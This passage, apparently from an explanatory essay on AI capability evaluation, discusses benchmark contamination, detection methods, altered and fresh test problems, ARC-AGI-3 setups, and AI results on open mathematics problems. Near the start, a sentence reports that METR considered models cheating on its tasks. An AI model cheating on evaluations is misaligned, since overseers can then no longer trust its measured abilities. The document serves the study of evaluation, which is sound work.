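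Whether a false pass or a false fail is worse depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital that wants an AI system to calculate drug doses without supervision should worry most about a false pass, so it should set a high pass mark, require success on every repeated attempt, and count any doubtful success as a failure.

For a dangerous skill such as hacking, a false fail is usually worse, because people may release a system without the safeguards it needs. The tester should set a lower pass mark and give more weight to whether the system succeeds at least once. METR took this approach when it assessed whether models developed soon after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could pose catastrophic risks. It deliberately used a high projection, a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and judged that even 20 hours would be too short for the risks it was considering. It also found that counting cheating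 as success would not have changed its conclusion.

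## How much familiar training data raises a score

A score above the pass mark can still mislead if the model has seen the problems before. *Contamination* is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists three sources of contamination: web pages that quote test problems, artificial training data built from those problems, and public datasets that include parts of the test.

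### Four degrees of familiarity

A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left? A model that answers 22 may have trained on something more or less similar:

| Degree | What the training data contain | What the model could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | The same text, perhaps with the answer | Remembering "22" |
| Reworded problem | Six boxes hold a dozen buns each, and a café buys 50 | Remembering that this situation leads to 22 |
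| Same template | 8 trays of 15 rolls, with 70 sold | Multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third |
| Same type | Two-step word problems about other things | Knowing how to turn a story into arithmetic |

*Soft contamination* is the presence of reworded problems, which have the same content as a test problem but different text.

People practise on past problems too, and nobody thinks a law student cheats by working through old exam papers. The exam stands for a much larger body of problems, and practice that helps with the exam should help about as much with the rest. Contamination breaks that link. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a domain, but 30% of the test problems were in its training data and it solves 95% of those. Its score will be

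0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 95% = 70.5%,

which is over ten points too high as an estimate for the domain.

Exact copies and rewordings are therefore nearly always a flaw, because they help with the particular problems in the test. Whether practice on the same template or type is a flaw depends on what the tester claims. Training on thousands of other two-step word problems is ordinary learning if the claim is only that a model can solve two-step word problems, but it makes the score much weaker evidence that the model can reason through unfamiliar problems. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models, counts a training example as contaminated only if it matches a test problem in both meaning and what it asks for. Similar problems that someone wrote independently don't count.

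### Searching the training data

The easiest way to find contamination is to look for word sequences that the training data shares with test questions. *K2-Horizon* searched its training data for eight-token sequences that also appeared in a test question, extended each match as far as it went, and deleted the documents that matched most closely. It found little contamination but acknowledges that this method can't detect paraphrased or translated problems.

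Comparing texts by meaning catches more. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to search the training data of Olmo 3, an Ai2 model whose data are public. Similarity alone was a poor way to identify equivalent content. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 had equivalent content, compared with between 60% and 85% of pairs above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. A filter that deleted everything above 0.8 would remove some harmless texts and miss every equivalent with a lower similarity.

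The researchers therefore asked another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge the closest matches. They concluded that Olmo 3's training data contain equivalents of 76% of their test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and of every test problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The MBPP result is not very surprising, since beginners' exercises are common and resemble each other.

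Three things affect how far to trust these percentages:

- The judge made mistakes. In a check against human labels, it missed about 30% of the CodeForces cases in which the test problem was a special case of a training problem, and it rarely made the opposite mistake. This makes contamination look rarer than it is.
- The result depends on how far the search goes. If the researchers looked only at the closest match for each CodeForces problem, 28% had an equivalent. With the hundred closest matches, about 78% did. They also searched only 1% of the text from the main stage of training, so they probably missed some equivalents.
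- The definition was loose. In a final check of selected matches, the judge could count a training problem as equivalent if it gave significant insight into how to solve a major part of the test problem. That is closer to practising a method than to seeing the same problem in other words.

Duplicate removal can miss exact copies too. Ai2 made strong efforts to remove duplicates, yet Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's 1,000 logic puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage.

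### Judging from the model's behaviour

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a method called CoDeC that needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. If a test is new to the model, seeing one of its problems usually makes the next one easier to predict, because the model picks up the style and format. If the model has memorised the test, the extra problem adds little and can disrupt its recall. The method has three steps:

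1. Measure how probable the model finds the text of a problem.
2. Put another problem from the same test in front of it and measure again.
3. Do this for every problem, and calculate the share for which the probability fell.

If the probability fell for 850 of 1,000 problems, the contamination score is 85%. The researchers tested the method on 13 models whose training data was known. In 99.9% of comparisons, a dataset that was in the training data scored higher than one that was not. For three older methods, the figure was between 76% and 90%.

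However, CoDeC's contamination score doesn't distinguish between degrees of familiarity. After the researchers trained a model on part of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the score was also high on MMLU questions left out of the training. Training on cropped or altered questions raised the score as well. Some unseen datasets also score as high as 60%, for example because their texts are too varied for one to help predict another. The researchers advise treating a score above 80% as a warning and comparing several models on the same test.

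*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied CoDeC to four small models. On GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, their contamination scores ranged from 21% for a Gemma model to 78% for a Falcon model. On a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators, all four scored zero. The paper concludes that only memorised text can explain the difference. But an example showing how the redefined operators work is unusually helpful, so it might raise a model's confidence whether or not the model had memorised the original test.

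### Copies of a test in small models

Researchers can measure how much test problems in the training data raise a score by adding the problems on purpose, since finding them there doesn't show the size of the effect. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 contest problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but scores rose sharply at around a hundred copies.

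When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even heavily contaminated models solved practically none of them, which suggests that the models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics. One wrong word can make the rest of a memorized solution wrong, so making the models choose their words more randomly also lowered their scores. The scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones.

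A hundred copies came to about 140 million tokens, which was 2% of the largest model's training data but would be only about 0.0005% of the 30 trillion tokens that Meta used for some versions of Llama 4. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training on more fresh text weakened the effect. Their largest model had only 344 million parameters, far too few to solve contest problems, so it could score well only by memorising. A more capable model might learn something general from the same copies.

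Smaller amounts of test data in training have had mixed effects. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that including five copies of a test in the main stage of training gave no consistent advantage. One model gained a clear lead just after training on the problems, then lost it as training continued. Later fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) could restore an advantage, which reached 4% in the smallest model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's own report on the model, removing contamination lowered scores on some tests but not on others. All of GSM8K had leaked into the data, yet the model scored higher on it when trained without the leaked problems, possibly because their format didn't match the test's.

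### Training on equivalents

Spiesberger and colleagues carried out similar experiments with reworded problems and larger models. They split each test in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or equivalents of the problems in one half, and tested it on both halves. They also gave it a related test that no one had adapted for the training:

| Test | Extra training | Practised half | Other half | Related test |
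|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | None | – | 66% | 28% |
| | Exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| | Equivalents | 86% | 86% | 29% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | None | – | 46% | 55% |
| | Exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| | Equivalents | 55% | 54% | 67% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | None | – | 37% | 50% |
| | Exact copies | 48% | 43% | 50% |
| | Equivalents | 39% | 36% | 49% |

The MuSR equivalents shown here are new stories built on the same clues and culprit, and the ZebraLogic equivalents are paraphrases. Training instead on the texts with the most similar embeddings, excluding equivalents, left the MuSR score about the same.

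The last column matters most. Testers usually take a gain on the unpractised half as a sign of skill, because it can't come from remembering the answers, as a gain on the practised half could. But the problems in both halves are built the same way. Every murder mystery in MuSR has two suspects and a story generated from facts about means, motive and opportunity. A model could learn how to read these stories without getting better at other kinds of detective work. The only way to find out is to test the model on problems that require the same skill but are built differently.

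On MuSR, the extra training added about 20 points on the unseen half and almost nothing on the related test. The researchers call this *shallow generalization*, meaning that a model improves on unseen problems from the same test but not on related tests. If they are right, a tester who checked the model only on unseen MuSR problems would wrongly conclude that it had become a much better reasoner.

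The evidence for shallow generalization is weaker than the table suggests, and it depends mostly on MuSR. The related test for MuSR was True Detective, on which Olmo 3 scores close to chance, so its score might not rise even if the model had improved. Training on ZebraLogic equivalents didn't raise the score on ZebraLogic itself, so there was no gain to carry over. Training on MBPP equivalents raised the score on the related test, HumanEval, by 12 points, more than on the unseen half of MBPP. That looks like ordinary learning, although the rise is only about twice its standard error.

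Olmo 3 also learned to solve the mysteries from worked solutions by stronger models. In a shorter version of the experiment, it reached about 86% with solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 92%, and about 82% with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84%. It may have learned, in part, how a better model approaches such stories.

### A more realistic dose

In the experiments above, every training example came from the test or resembled it. To estimate a realistic dose, Spiesberger and colleagues looked at the 0.1% of training texts most similar to each MBPP problem and found that about 40% were equivalents. That is 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in every 10,000 texts. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, replacing 500 of these with equivalents of MuSR problems, four for each of 125 problems. The table compares the results after ten passes through the data with those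 of the same models trained on ordinary examples only:

| Model | Gain on practised problems | Gain on other MuSR problems |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Equivalents raised scores on problems the models had not practised at least about as much as exact copies did, so deleting only the exact copies would not have prevented the increase.

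The amount of equivalent training data may not be realistic for MuSR. Basic Python exercises have many natural equivalents, but the researchers found none for the murder mysteries in the Olmo 3 data they searched. Olmo 3's gain also appeared late. Halfway through training, it had no lead over the model trained on ordinary examples on the unpractised problems, and part of its final lead arose because that model had got worse.

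Some people question whether shallow generalization matters in practice, since developers could aim to train on every common task, and users would then rarely ask for anything unfamiliar. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that such a model could be useful, but say that developers should then say openly that their aim has changed. They add that even very good coverage of familiar tasks may not be equivalent to the ability to handle new ones.

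### A fresh copy of a school test

Another way to measure the effect of familiarity is to write a new test that is as similar as possible to the old one. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without any help from AI. The researchers matched the two tests on the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match:

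- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the odd one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new test was no harder.

Some models, including most of the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved over half of it.

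The strongest models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough not to need the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for just one of its models.

Contamination didn't fully explain the gaps either. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but there were clear exceptions. One model with a large gap assigned the text a rather low probability. It had been trained with automatic feedback on its reasoning steps, which may have taught it GSM8K's solution methods without the problems themselves. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also create a gap by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever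 version of a model scores best on the public test. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that the two tests may differ in some unmatched way, and that scores alone can't distinguish this from memorisation.

Later results are also mixed. In *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the SDAR-Chat models scored up to 88.4% on GSM8K but 2–7% lower on GSM1k. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (2025) compared GSM8K with a different revision of it and found that two models with about 70 billion parameters had no gap when they could reason step by step, but a significant one when they had to answer at once. Familiarity may help most when a model can't work out the answer first.

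### How much of a high score it explains

Even deliberate contamination doesn't guarantee a high score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of examples and tested it on six benchmarks:

| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3% |
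| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

Training on the leaked benchmarks raised the model's score by about 11 points, but it still failed nearly half the problems it had trained on. Training on a much larger set of legitimate practice problems raised the score by about 19 points. When Zawalski and colleagues applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models, most scored well below the level that suggests direct training on a test, and the largest models generally had very low CoDeC scores.

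These results make it implausible that leaked answers account for most of what leading models can do. But leaks could still distort comparisons between models, because a gap of 11 points is often larger than the gap between two competitors. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites a finding that contamination raised scores about 2.5 times as much in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion. Contamination can therefore change a ranking even if every model saw the same leaked answers.

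Contamination can also distort the comparison between levels. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy problems are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled conditions and fewer people share them. That would inflate scores most at the lower levels. But in Olmo 3's training data, 70% or more of the larger ZebraLogic puzzles had exact copies, a higher share than for the test as a whole.

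In programming, too, contamination seems to raise scores most at the upper levels. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the scores of ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified without the problems it flagged as contaminated. On bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, every score fell by more than 20% of its original value, compared with less than 10% on bugs that take less time. Difficulty may explain some of these drops, though. If the contaminated bugs were also easier than others at their level, removing them would lower the score of even a model that had never seen them.

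### Public and private tasks

Testers can prevent many leaks by keeping their problems secret. If only part of a test is secret, they can compare results on the two parts. METR did this with its time-horizon suite, in which 34 of the 228 tasks have public statements and solutions. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% time horizons by only 5–10%, and sometimes raised them. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7.

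Most of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. On four of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. RE-Bench tasks require the solver to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimisation tasks. METR therefore suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

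That seems the most likely explanation, because leaving out the public tasks also removed every RE-Bench task from the suite. The comparison can't separate the effect of publication from the effect of losing one type of problem. Anthropic's statement also covers only the tasks themselves, not equivalents that might have reached the training data by accident. A better design would randomly choose which tasks of each type and length to publish.

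### What private tests leave open

A private test can still leak, because outsiders usually have to send the problems to a company's servers to test its model. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on the problems but kept back a few extra ones in case they did. Secrecy may also be temporary. The researchers promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, and it is now on Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A new model's score on GSM1k could therefore be as contaminated as its score on GSM8K.

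Secrecy also doesn't stop other people from writing the same problem. Duplication is a particular concern at the lower levels, because there are few ways to ask a beginner to reverse a list. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) warns that private or artificial data alone can't guarantee that a test is free of contamination. Secrecy doesn't prevent a developer from training on thousands of problems of the same type either, which may be what raised scores on the unseen half of MuSR.

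Replacing a leaked test can introduce other faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Fewer people can find such faults in a private test.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that testers report results on a second test of the same skill alongside each main one, and that they choose one on which the model scores well above chance. The second test must also be neither too similar to the first nor too different from it. A similar problem arises in *GDPevo* (2026), a set of business tasks for AI agents that learn from experience. If the practice tasks demonstrate the exact procedure in the test, an improvement may only show that the agent reused a template. If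 the practice tasks and the test have nothing in common, a lack of improvement shows nothing about the agent's ability to learn. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance what knowledge should carry over and what will change.

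## Success on altered, new and unsolved problems

A model's training data may contain a test's problems or reworded versions of them, so testers also look for problems that familiarity alone shouldn't be enough to solve. They can alter old problems, use contests and games that the model hasn't seen, or set problems that nobody has solved. Familiarity can help most with altered problems, because they still resemble the originals, and least with unsolved ones, because there was no solution to memorise.

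### One school problem, altered four ways

Lena saves £6 a week. How many weeks will she need to save at least £48? The answer is 8. A tester can alter this problem in four ways:

| Change | Altered problem | Answer | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Omar saves £6 a week and wants at least £48 | 8 | – |
| Numbers | Lena saves £7 a week and wants at least £91 | 13 | 8, from memory |
| Irrelevant fact | Lena saves £6 a week, her brother saves £2 a week, and she wants at least £48 | 8 | 6, from 48 / (6 + 2) |
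| Method | Lena saves £6 in the first week and £6 more each week than the week before, and wants at least £48 | 4 | 8, from 48 / 6 |

A model that had memorised the answer "8" would still solve the versions with a new name or an irrelevant fact, so success on those versions proves little by itself. A model that always divided the target by the first amount would also solve the version with new numbers, and would fail only the version that requires a different method.

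*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, into templates and filled in each one 50 times with different names and numbers. Every model the researchers tested did worse when the numbers changed. They also added remarks that looked relevant but were not, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, and scores fell by up to 65%.

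The paper suggested that models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. The results with irrelevant facts support this better than the results with new numbers do. Each set had only 100 problems, so the score of a model with a true success rate of 80% could easily vary by 4 points from set to set by chance, but chance can't explain the 65% drop with irrelevant facts.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of contest problems, and made two altered versions of each. The "simple" version could still be solved by the original method. The "hard" version changed about as few words but made the original method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the hard versions than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 13 points lower. In some cases the models applied the original method without checking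 that it still worked.

### Telling a trap from a harder problem

The main objection to these studies is that an altered problem may simply be harder. The version with Lena's rising savings requires a running total, which is more work than one division. *MATH-Perturb* says that its hard versions require more difficult skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that they are somewhat more complex.

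A tester can measure how much harder the altered problems are by giving both versions to people. Suppose people solve 80% of the originals and 60% of the altered problems, a difference of about one unit on the Rasch scale. The same increase in difficulty would lower a model's score from 95% to 88%, so only a larger fall, such as one to 70%, would need another explanation.

People make the same mistake as the models. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jars, all solvable by one method. Most kept using that method on later puzzles that had a much simpler solution, and many failed a puzzle on which the method didn't work. The best control group is therefore people who have practised the original problems, as the model may have. If these people make the same mistakes as often as the model, the mistakes aren't evidence that the model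 lacks some understanding that people have.

Human results can't fully explain why a model fails an altered problem, because a change that makes the problem slightly harder for people may make it much harder for a model. A tester can look for the cause by writing other problems that need the same new method but don't resemble the originals. If the model solves these but fails the altered problems, the resemblance misled it. If it fails both, it probably can't use the new method.

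The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what current models (as of late 2026) can do. New and unsolved problems provide much better evidence of that.

### Contests held after training

A model can't have trained on contest problems written after its training ended. MathArena, a project led by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, and LiveCodeBench Pro does much the same with programming contests. Testers have to be quick because once solutions are online, a model with web search can look them up, and newer models may train on them.

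In June 2025, the best model on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of new programming problems, solved 53% of the medium problems in a single attempt and none of the hard ones. In September, an experimental OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, the leading programming contest for university students, where the best human team solved 11. The two tests used different problems and conditions, so comparing them doesn't give a rate of progress. But the second result shows that an AI system could solve hard programming problems it had never seen.

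A new problem may still call for a familiar method. The first problem of the 2025 AIME, the American school contest, asks for the bases above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 has to divide 56, so b is 21 or 49. A model that had never seen this problem could have met the trick many times, as any well-prepared contestant has. Solving it is good evidence of skill at contest mathematics, but weaker evidence that the model can deal with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

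A model can score lower on a new contest than on last year's even if contamination played no part. The two AIME papers in a year have only 30 problems between them, so if a model's true success rate is 80% in both years, its scores will typically differ by about 10 points by chance alone. One year's problems may also be harder, and experts' difficulty ratings correct for that only roughly.

### Games without instructions

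ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar tasks. The system plays simple turn-based games without instructions and must work out the rules, and even the goal, by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, launched it in March 2026. Every leading model scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

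By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 100% with the adapted setup.

The two setups use the same games but differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, between requests, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

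This made an enormous difference to GPT-6 Astra, whatever its reasoning setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost perfectly in the adapted setup, which preserved its reasoning, so most of its failures in the standard setup probably came from losing track of what it had worked out rather than from the games being too hard. On games it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one.

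OpenAI complained about the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first stage. Sol completed all six stages when its reasoning was preserved and its older context was condensed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a common setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair.

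Each side is right about a different use of the score. The standard results are better for comparing models from different companies, because a gap between two adapted results could come from the companies' software. The adapted result is a better guide to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. Its test conditions were also closer to those in which people played, since people remember the previous turn without writing it down. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

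### How a model learns a new game

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each stage of each game, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the adapted setup at its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of stages, and about half as many on average. The median excludes people who gave up, so it probably overstates how efficient the typical player was.

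ARC Prize found that leading models tend to play a game about as efficiently as people once they have worked out its rules. This is good evidence against blind trial and error. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might eventually finish the games but would need far more exploration than people.

Astra's notes also show that it worked out rules during play. It invented a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a small program to find its way through a maze with guards, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened.

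General familiarity could still help a model if it has practised on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, or on thousands of other puzzle games, and learned how such games tend to work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on a competition leaderboard with no internet access and no training on the test games. The system tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed or rejected. But one of the versions selected for the competition used a model with extra training on recordings of the system's own attempts at tasks, so practice may have contributed.

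A near-perfect score therefore shows that a model can learn new games of this type, which is real transfer, but not that it can learn any unfamiliar task. ARC Prize points out that in these games, unlike in most of life, the same action always has the same effect and the goal is fixed. The organization doesn't consider Astra's score proof of human-like general intelligence.

### Problems that nobody had solved

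On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the shares that the model solved completely or in part, which work out roughly as follows:

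| Result | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solution | 235 | 6% |
| Solution of special cases | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 37 | 1% |
| No published result | 3,630 | 91% |

Human help can't explain much of this success. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

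By 10 October, 42% of the results had complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, which is sometimes easy. One of the most important results is a partial form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of prime numbers. Its proof is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is only nine lines and uses a standard definition.

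The results without Lean proofs were more vulnerable to mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. A paper on whether equations have solutions in fractions also depends on two other new results from the release. Because one error can invalidate several of the 372 results, they are not all independent successes.

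### Competence beyond recall

A model can't recall a solution that didn't exist, although some problems are listed as open only because people have overlooked a paper that solves them. Recalling such a paper could explain a few successes on obscure problems, but not a result like the partial Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists had sought for generations.

Sceptics can still say that the model only recombined known ideas. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* observed in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had so far applied known techniques. The later Riemann proof introduces a new tool, but by its own account it mainly combines two existing methods. Human mathematicians routinely do the same. Frank Calegari, a mathematician, said that nobody had imagined anyone proving this result without also proving the full hypothesis. Adamczewski and Bloom's paper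 on open Erdős problems describes a spectrum that starts with a model reproducing a published solution and, further along, includes combining known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research.

One of their problems had no known solution for a model to copy. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has the property that no two of its subsets have the same sum. Repeated doubling also gives such a set, {1, 2, 4, 8}, but its largest number is 8 instead of 7. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number could be, and conjectured that for a set of n numbers it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by constructing sets whose largest number is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

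Adamczewski and Bloom also let Astra try most of their 68 conjectures several times, with larger budgets and other settings than in the main test:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 |
| No. 1 (sets with different sums) | 2 of 4 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 |

On a first look, the six solutions to No. 74 used three distinct arguments between them, as did the four solutions to No. 126. A model repeating one remembered text would be unlikely to produce different arguments for the same problem.

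An average would not show this pattern, as with GPT-5 on METR's tasks. Two of the five problems would probably have seemed too hard for Astra if the researchers had stopped after one attempt, because it solved each of them in only one of three attempts.

### Announced successes and fixed sets

Solving an open problem can show that a system is capable of something, but not how often it succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures. When OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in August 2026, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

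The October release was better because it gave the number of problems attempted. But a success rate means little unless readers also know how the problems were chosen. The October rate was 9% including partial results and 6% without them. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, while Astra solved 3% of Adamczewski and Bloom's deliberately difficult set. Many other Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods.

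Suppose experts have neglected a tenth of the problems in a set and tried hard to solve the rest. A model that solves 60% of the neglected problems and none of the others scores 6%. A second model that solves 6% of each kind gets the same score, but only the second has solved any of the problems that experts had tried hard to solve.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems fixes its set of problems in advance so that later results can be counted out of a stable total. It had 50 problems in July 2026. A panel of mathematicians helps grade them by how significant a solution would be, which isn't the same as difficulty. Epoch AI tests the leading models itself and gives them four runs at each problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run, according to its *About FrontierMath*.

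The answer to each problem must be something a program can check, such as a large table of numbers with a certain property. That excludes most open problems, which require a proof of a general statement. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, describes the requirements as somewhat unnatural. Even a perfect system might not solve every problem, because the required object may not exist. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so the highest possible score is between 60% and 90%.

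Epoch AI has also removed from the set the first problem that AI solved, a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal, but its *FrontierMath* records that the company removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. That judgment may be correct, but if testers downgrade problems after AI solves them, the remaining set will make AI look weaker than it is.

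It can also be hard to say who solved a problem. When a team of people and AI constructed a long-sought equation linked to the mathematical object M23, one of the researchers said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first counted this as a human solution. In September it added the label "human + AI" for cases in which AI was essential but didn't work alone, and relabelled several problems. A team's success is weaker evidence of what the AI system could do alone.

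### Why a share of open problems is not a level

Testers can't reliably sort open problems into levels, because nobody knows how difficult an open problem is until someone solves it. Experts have tried for decades to solve some of them, while others have had little attention. A failure is therefore hard to interpret, and a success doesn't show that the system could solve other problems from the same list.

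Success on open problems doesn't guarantee success on easier tasks either. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous old problem about networks. The same model scored 7.8% in the standard setup on ARC-AGI-3's games, which members of the public can solve. The setup explains much of that score, but a reader who knew only about the conjecture would not have expected it.

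Testers can estimate a problem's difficulty level more closely by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, as the First Proof project does. There is no published solution for the model to reproduce, and the testers know that every problem is solvable and roughly how hard it was for an expert. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an attempt at all ten problems in the first round. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

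That is an impressive result on research mathematics, but ten problems are very few. Even if they were a random sample of such problems, seven successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 39%. This rate counts a problem as solved if at least one of the four systems solved it, so the rate for any single system could be lower.

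## Whether the way an answer is produced matters

Most test problems have known answers, and a system can usually get them right in more than one way. Two systems with the same score may therefore differ greatly in which other problems they can solve.

### Four ways to reach a right answer

| Method | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
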